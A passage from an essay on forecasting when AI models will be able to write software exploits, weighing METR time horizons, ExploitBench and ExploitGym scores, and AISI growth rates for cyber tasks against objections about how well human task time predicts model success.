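The time an expert needs to build an exploit may only loosely predict whether a model can build it. Exploits with more dependent steps take longer, and models should fail at them more often. But an exploit can also take longer because a person has to read a lot of unfamiliar code, which models do quickly. Weaker models on ExploitBench did much better on WebAssembly flaws than on compiler flaws, and the type of flaw may have mattered more than the hours an expert would need. ExploitGym and ExploitBench score models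 without reference to human time, so their published scores can't show how closely it tracks model success.

A strong relationship on short tasks might not hold for longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than METR's. Difficulty could level off beyond 30 hours, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and models would then progress quickly from tasks that take people a few days to tasks that take several weeks. It could also rise more steeply, which would delay every date in the table. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, gives a similar caution, treating horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people timed and the tasks chosen.

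### Broad ability without a date

These objections weaken the predicted dates more than the idea that models get better at exploitation as they get better at other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into hours. After rescaling, their ability scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's chart can therefore track ability on software tasks even if a horizon of "12 hours" isn't a literal guide to what a model can do.

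This ability seems to overlap with exploit writing, since both require a model to understand code, run experiments and recover from errors. AISI's growth rate for cyber tasks was close to the one it calculated from METR's software results, and METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Exploit scores have mostly risen with newer models from the same company, although Opus 4.7 scored below Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

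A forecaster could use the general growth rate but start from exploit results instead of a software horizon. The forecast would then not depend on a fixed delay between fields, and the forecaster could correct it with each new exploit result. It would still require a growth rate for exploit success, and two or three generations of models are too few to estimate that precisely. AISI likewise takes its own series as evidence of rapid progress, but not of when AI will reach any particular threshold.
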